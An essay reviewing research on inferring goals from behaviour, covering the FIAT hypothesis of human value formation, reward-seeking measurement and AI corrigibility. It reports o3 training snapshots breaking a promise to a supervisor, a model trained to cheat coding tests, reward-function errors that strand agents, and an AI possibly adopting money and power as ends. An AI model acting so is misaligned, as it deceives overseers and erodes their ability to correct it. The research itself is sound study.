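Even if you know what an agent is trying to maximize, you can't always predict its choices in one setting from watching it in another. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly what each one does for its patients. Doctors then want to use it for people who also take a drug for their blood pressure. Two models of how the treatments work fit everything seen so far. Under one, the treatments would score 0.2 and 0.8 on average in the new patients, and under the other, 0.8 and 0.4. Observers can't tell from the AI's behavior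 which model it has, so they can't predict which treatment it will choose. Bellot and his colleagues also prove when an observer can rule out at least one choice, which is easier if the new circumstances were common in the old setting. Prediction is even harder for an observer who doesn't know the AI's goal, because a surprising choice could come from unexpected beliefs or from unexpected ends.

An experimenter can learn more by making a means useless and seeing whether the agent still pursues it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the language model GPT-OSS-20B in small grid mazes, where it had to reach a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key in all of 100 runs. A model that wanted to reach the square would do this, but so would one that wanted keys.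 With the door gone, the model picked up the key in 17% of runs, so the key was mostly a means. The key still attracted the model somewhat, since 75% of its wasted moves went towards it. In another maze, which had two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model collected the key 67% of the time. The experimenters had told the model its goal, so they were testing how it pursued a known end, not searching for a hidden one. They also decoded a rough map of the maze from the model's internal activity, including the positions of the model and the goal, and found that its moves were broadly consistent with that map.

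In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) applied a more elaborate version of this approach to an end nobody had chosen. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's outputs and training strengthens whatever scores well. The model may learn to pursue the grader's approval instead of what its developers want, which the researchers call reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and a well-meaning one behave alike. The researchers therefore changed what the model believed, so that the two ends would lead to different actions.

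They took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that the grader prefers a certain style of code, f, while OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. If R is how often a copy uses style f, then

gap = R(grader wants f, leadership doesn't) − R(leadership wants f, grader doesn't)

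and a large positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. It wouldn't have been enough to teach the model only the grader's preference, because a model that wanted to please its users might infer that they shared it. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, where the model might disbelieve them or recognize a test.

They applied the method to snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needs to finish. The documents for this task were about honesty rather than coding style. A late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty, and 9% of the time after learning the reverse. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%.

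To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please the user, one the grader and one the leadership. On short programming tasks the method identified all three correctly, but on three other sets of tasks the user-pleasing model slightly favored the grader. They also tested a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had independently trained in a way that led it to cheat on coding tests. Its average gap in favor of the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For a weaker cheater based on another model, the gap rose from 2 to 15 points.

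The evidence of a rise during training comes from a single run, and the invented documents may have changed the models in unintended ways. For Benson-Tilsen's question, a bigger limitation is that the method doesn't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants it to avoid modification or gain influence later. Approval from graders is useful for many ends. To tell these models apart, an experimenter would need a situation in which approval no longer helped with the further end, and would have to guess what that end might be before setting one up.

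### Mistaking a means for an end

AI systems face the same problem when they infer people's ends from their choices. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, imagine Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like the taste of vegetables, or she may dislike it and eat them to be healthy. An assistant that assumes she likes the taste will cook more vegetables, even though she might have preferred a healthier ice cream.

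They show how serious this mistake can be with a three-state example. An agent starts in a common state worth 0. Each time it tries to move on, it has a small probability ε of reaching an intermediate state worth −1. From there it can stay, or move to a final state worth a large amount M and then return to the start. The best policy is to keep moving, which earns an average of ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε) per step. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, that is about 0.97.

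Suppose the agent's reward function mistakenly gives the intermediate state 5 instead of −1. By that measure, staying there earns 5 per step and moving on earns only about 1.03, because each visit to the final state means a long wait afterwards. So the agent stays, and by the true measure it earns −1 per step forever, which is the worst possible result. More generally, let V be a state's value, which includes the reward it is likely to lead to later, and suppose that the agent's reward function is, up to scale and a constant,

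(1 − β) · r + β · V

where r is the true reward and β measures how far the function confuses means with ends. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed β above 0, however small, the agent ends up with the worst result once M is large enough and ε small enough.

They also show how such a reward function could arise. A common method of learning rewards assumes that people choose only for the immediate reward. If people instead compare single steps with later benefits in mind, as they often do, the method learns V plus a constant. The proofs cover only simple cases like this one, and the authors expect their definition of confusion to be too strict for real settings. But they cite an earlier experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent with a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

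## How humans come by their values, and what follows for alignment

In *Do humans derive values from fictitious imputed coherence?* (November 2022), Benson-Tilsen suggests that people guess at their own ends, much as an assistant watching Alice eat vegetables has to guess at hers, and that the guess then comes true because they adopt whatever goal they infer. He calls this the FIAT (Fictitious Imputed Adopted Telos) hypothesis.

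### From drives to goals

A newborn has reflexes, hunger, an aversion to pain and an interest in faces, but no principles or life goals. The inborn drives already push behavior in particular directions. According to the hypothesis, many of a person's values grow out of them in a loop:

1. Inborn drives produce behavior.
2. The person interprets this behavior as if it came from a coherent agent, and works out what such an agent would have been trying to do.
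3. The person adopts that goal and pursues it further than the drives did, with more planning and less internal conflict.
4. This produces new behavior, which the person interprets in turn.

The agent is fictitious because the early behavior came from separate drives, and nothing in the person was pursuing the goal yet. People also interpret their parents and leaders this way. Benson-Tilsen borrows an example from Jordan Peterson's *Maps of Meaning*, in which a toddler reaches for a glass sculpture and her mother grabs her hand. The girl learns that touching the sculpture gets her into trouble, and also that her mother cares more about the sculpture than about her exploring.

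The hypothesis might explain why people make plans to save food and avoid dying, even though evolution couldn't put "food" or "death" into a utility function, because each person has to learn those concepts after birth. Evolution could, however, build in drives that mostly keep people fed and alive, along with a tendency to look for the goal behind those drives and adopt it.

Benson-Tilsen uses fear of death as an example of how people come by their values. People avoid pain, illness, getting lost, being trapped, being weak and being alone. Death resembles an extreme version of all these things, so an agent that set out to avoid them would avoid death too. Someone who notices this pattern in their own behavior can adopt avoiding death as a goal, even though none of their drives is about death.

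Snakes are a weaker example. Infants take a special interest in snakes but don't clearly fear them, while perhaps 40% of adults say they do. On the FIAT account, a child notices their own habit of looking at snakes, concludes that snakes must be important, and guesses that the reason is danger. Benson-Tilsen asks why the child wouldn't conclude instead that snakes are good to eat. Infants also stare at human faces, and people don't generally grow up to treat faces as threats. He wonders whether there is anything the hypothesis couldn't "explain".

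He also applies it to people who seem to want money or power for its own sake, with no plans for using it. They may have pursued it as a means for so long that they concluded it was their end. An observer who drew that conclusion earlier would have been wrong at first, but right once the person had drawn it too.

### What the hypothesis leaves open

Benson-Tilsen admits that he hasn't said how a person chooses among the goals that would make sense of their behavior. He quotes Sam Eisenstat's remark that "interpretation needs a criterion". When several goals fit the behavior equally well, the person's choice, like that of someone watching the farmer, depends entirely on which goals seemed likely beforehand. If people are born expecting certain goals, those expectations determine much of what the hypothesis says interpretation determines.

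*Secrets of the eliminati*, an older essay with a similar account, denies that even the fear of death reflects a single underlying preference. People run from burning buildings, but most who think about dying of old age don't sign up for cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them later. You could infer from the first behavior that they hate death, or from the second that they don't much mind it. On this account, people guess at their opinion of death from their mixed behaviors, and if they want to be consistent, they may then change some of those behaviors to fit.

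Several more familiar processes could also produce what looks like an adopted goal. People copy one another, sometimes without adopting the goal behind what they copy. They also tend to stick to plans they have already made. Someone who keeps putting money into a failing project may have concluded from their earlier spending that it was worthwhile, or may just be biased towards finishing things. Benson-Tilsen replies that such a bias could be one of the ways evolution implemented FIAT, since he doesn't picture FIAT as a single module in the brain. This makes the hypothesis more biologically plausible but also harder to refute.

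Imitation can also contribute to FIAT. An apprentice might first copy a master's movements, then work out what they are for and so be able to improve on them. Benson-Tilsen compares this to how children regularize the language they hear. A child who infers goals from their parents' behavior may end up with simpler and stricter versions than the parents hold. Benson-Tilsen suggests this could explain both the fanaticism of some converts and some moral progress.

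He offers one prediction that would separate FIAT from signalling, the theory that people merely act as if they hold a value to impress others. Both theories predict that people will act on an admired value in public. FIAT strongly predicts that they will also do so in private, whereas signalling predicts this only weakly, because people might worry about getting caught or want to practise. But the test wouldn't separate FIAT from habit or from values learned directly from others, since those also persist in private.

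### Readers' replies

A commenter on the essay said that Jeff Hawkins's book *On Intelligence* had already proposed FIAT under another name. In the commenter's account, the cortex plans purely by prediction. It learns a model of the person from their early reflexes and predicts what they will do next, and the person mostly does it. By itself this would leave adults imitating their baby selves, so other parts of the brain have to react to the predictions and push behavior towards greater agency. Benson-Tilsen saw a strong resemblance but thought that FIAT leaves more room for pursuing distant goals with a model of the world. He added that FIAT can be partial, making a few corrections towards coherence and leaving the rest of a person's incoherent behavior alone.

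Another reader argued that FIAT is a special case of the way people understand anything, and gave the golden rule as an example. You easily see that "you do X to me" is like "I do X to you", and soon you move without noticing from "you shouldn't do X to me" to "I shouldn't do X to you". Later, perhaps because you have to explain to your child why something was wrong, you put the rule into words. It becomes more credible because it makes sense of things you already believed, such as that lying and stealing are bad. You then look for problem cases and more precise wording, and may end up with something like Kant's principle that you should act only on maxims you could will as universal laws.

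People treat a scientific hypothesis the same way, and no one asks what goal a coherent agent would have had. The example shows that people can get from scattered reactions to a general value without FIAT, though it doesn't show that FIAT never happens. Benson-Tilsen had himself suggested that fairness might not be a FIAT value, since people could arrive at it through symmetry while learning to live with their neighbors.

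The reader who brought up *On Intelligence* also looked for a behavior that would refute FIAT. It would have to be too complex to be a reflex, something the person hadn't seen others do, and surprising even to them, yet achieve goals they plausibly had all along. The reader considered courtship, which people can't easily infer from their past behavior the first time, but thought imitation explained it. The reader then tentatively suggested gay sex in the 1800s and Christopher Thomas Knight's decision to live in the woods.

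Benson-Tilsen answered that cases like courtship could count against FIAT even where imitation might explain them, for example if there was also pressure against the behavior. But he wasn't sure that courtship is impossible to infer. Someone might feel good around a certain person, seek out their company, try to interest them, and gradually come to see themselves as wanting a life together. He called this a poor explanation so far, because it doesn't account for why people don't fall in love with everyone they do a favor for, but he thought it still showed that a FIAT-like process might be responsible. Without a fuller account of which interpretations people choose, it is hard to think of any behavior that couldn't be explained this way.

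### Evidence from psychology

Benson-Tilsen likens FIAT to the psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Compliance* describes the theory as the idea that people who freely do something often adopt attitudes consistent with it. Psychologists have used it to explain the foot-in-the-door effect, which Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser described in 1966. In the version Benson-Tilsen cites, people were much more likely to put a big ugly sign in their front yard if someone had first asked them to display a small one with a similar message. On the FIAT account, they infer from displaying the small sign that they care about the cause.

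The textbook chapter calls the technique remarkably effective and says that it often doubles or triples the share of people who agree. But according to *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*, reviews that pool many experiments tend to find small effects, and no one has since found one as large as the original. The same paper reports that in direct repetitions of the experiment, the technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland in 2003, and had no significant effect in either country in 2013.

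A small first step can have the opposite effect. Fish and Kaplan (1974), in *Does a "Foot-in-the-Door" Get You in or out?*, predicted that a first request that took little effort would substitute for later help. Their results from 151 people supported this, and they did not find the usual increase in helping. Benson-Tilsen mentions a related pattern, moral licensing, in which people who have done something good feel free to act against the same cause afterwards. A defender of FIAT could say that these people interpreted their good deed as doing their share and adopted that as the goal. But the hypothesis would then be compatible with both outcomes, so it couldn't predict which one would occur.

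Psychologists disagree about why the technique works when it does. Gamian-Wilk, in *Self-perception as a precondition of effectiveness of the foot-in-the-door technique*, argues that the first act changes people's self-image, which may make them more willing to comply later. Dolinski (2009) reports a result that poses "a serious challenge" to explanations based on self-perception.

Experiments on choice measure changes in what people value more directly. Lee and Holyoak (2023), in *Transient Value Refinements During Deliberation Facilitate Choice*, had 178 people rate 100 snacks on a scale from 1 to 100, choose between them in 50 pairs, and rate them all again. They measured how far the two snacks in each pair had moved apart:

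spread = (change in the chosen snack's rating) − (change in the rejected snack's rating)

If the chosen snack goes from 60 to 61 and the rejected one from 58 to 57, the gap between them widens by 2, about the average they found.

In the two of three groups that also rated both snacks while making each choice, the spread was there before people could look back at their choice and conclude that they must like what they picked. It averaged 4.0 points in the group that then clicked on a snack and 6.5 in the group whose ratings served as the choice. Some of the 6.5 may come from people exaggerating the difference because they had no other way to make their choice clear. By the final ratings, the spread had shrunk to 2.1 and 2.2. A larger spread during the choice went with faster and more confident decisions, so Lee and Holyoak think the shift helps people decide. That fits poorly with FIAT, in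 which a person interprets something they have already done.

There is also a statistical objection to the many older experiments that compared only the ratings before and after a choice. M. Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out in 2010 that such a spread can appear even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose each rating is a person's true liking v plus some random error, and someone gives snacks A and B the same first rating. If they then choose A, they probably liked it better all along:

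E[v(A) − v(B) | equal first ratings, A chosen] > 0

The next ratings will then tend to put A above B. Lee and Holyoak simulated the experiment with fixed preferences and noisy ratings, and concluded that this could not explain their results.

Another check comes from a brain-scanning experiment in which thirty people each made 210 choices among 60 snacks, after saying how much they would pay for each snack, up to $3. Their choices fit a rule in which a snack's value rises by δ each time the person chooses it and falls by δ each time they reject it. The best-fitting δ averaged $0.18. The rule fit better when applied to the choices in their real order than in reverse, which wouldn't happen if the values had stayed fixed. But this doesn't show that choosing a snack made people like it more, because a model in which people's state of mind drifts slowly produces much the same pattern. Someone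 who starts to crave salt will go on choosing salty snacks for a while, whether or not they draw any conclusion from those choices.

People also adjust their reasons to fit a decision. Simon and colleagues (2008) asked people to choose between job offers. Around the time of the decision, participants rated the chosen offer's good points more highly and its bad points as less important, and did the reverse for the rejected offer. Lee and Holyoak (2021), in *Coherence Shifts in Attribute Evaluations*, found a similar shift in how people judged the pleasure and nutrition of snacks. This shift is the closest these experiments come to the coherence in FIAT, but it covers only the two options being compared.

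The evidence makes it likely that people's actions and choices can go together with small changes in what they value afterwards, such as a lasting shift of two points in a hundred for a snack. It doesn't show that people imagine a whole coherent agent behind their behavior and adopt its goals. To show that, an experimenter would need to find people who noticed a pattern in their past behavior, saw a goal in it, and then pursued that goal by new means without being asked.

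### Unfinished wants

FIAT would in any case account for only some of what people want. In *Human wanting* (August 2023), Benson-Tilsen lists wants that people freely create, are born with, copy from others, or have had all along without noticing. The list also shows how hard it would be to write these wants down for an AI:

- Some are inconsistent. A person may want everyone to be completely free to choose, and also want there to be no torture anywhere.
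- Some are silent about most of the world. You can want people to have freedom of speech without wanting anything in particular to happen to the Andromeda galaxy.
- Some people can't put into words, such as a gut feeling against going down a certain alley.
- Some need further work from the person who has them. If you want to express yourself through art, you have to find out what "expression" and "yourself" mean.
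- Some would disappoint the person who got what they wanted, like a child who drops a new toy after a minute.
- Some concern other wants, such as wanting to have an appetite for healthy food.

Benson-Tilsen also describes what we expect of a person who deeply wants something. They will use new knowledge to pursue it, and if they can't achieve it directly, they will try to become someone who can. They will interpret the goal sensibly where it is ambiguous, and won't pursue it so far that it stops being good. They will also try to stay this way as they change. He doubts that all these features always go together, even in people. So if an AI acts as though it wants something, it would be a mistake to assume that it will also, for example, interpret the goal sensibly or keep it as it learns.

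This unfinished state is why Benson-Tilsen wants people to be able to correct every part of an AI. Being able to correct a list of goals wouldn't be enough, because every part of the AI affects how it and the people together pursue what they want. For example, if people could change the AI's stated goal but not how it interprets instructions, it would still interpret the new goal in the old way.

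The most contentious step is to include corrections that would end the AI's correctability. Benson-Tilsen compares this to the paradox of tolerance, the question of whether a tolerant society must tolerate people who would end tolerance. His own premise that people haven't finished working out what they want seems to count against this step. It gives them good reason to protect their ability to change their minds, which a ruinous correction could permanently remove. He doesn't answer this objection in the essay. The best reply is probably that an AI that could refuse such corrections would have to judge for itself which ones were ruinous, and if its judgment was faulty, people couldn't correct it. That supports giving people the final say, but it doesn't settle which people. Benson-Tilsen writes about what humanity wants, but the correction might come from one operator who is confused or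 acting under threat.

### Two ways of reading oneself

In *Ah Motiva 2*, Benson-Tilsen treats FIAT and corrigibility as two examples of a metavalue, a value that creates, removes or changes other values. Both involve a mind interpreting itself. With FIAT, a person interprets their drives and abilities as the clumsy efforts of some stronger mind. They might notice their hunger, fear of danger, instinct to protect children, and ability to reason about causes, and conclude that their purpose is to survive and reproduce. They then adopt that purpose.

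A corrigible AI also interprets itself, but as the flawed work of the people who built it. It treats its goals as stand-ins for a supergoal it doesn't know, and expects that pursuing them too hard would defeat their purpose. In his earlier FIAT essay, Benson-Tilsen similarly describes people as corrigible to a fiction. At any given moment, a person usually avoids sabotaging their other projects and lets one concern give way to another, as if deferring to a larger self, although no fully coherent one exists.

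The difference matters for alignment because the AI's makers do exist and can tell it that it has misread them. A person who follows FIAT settles the interpretation alone and becomes whatever they settle on. If an AI did the same after spending a long time gathering money and computing power for other purposes, it might conclude, like the people in Benson-Tilsen's example, that it wanted money and power. A corrigible AI would leave the question open and let people answer it. Benson-Tilsen describes how such a mind would reason about itself, but not how to build one that keeps reasoning this way as it grows.
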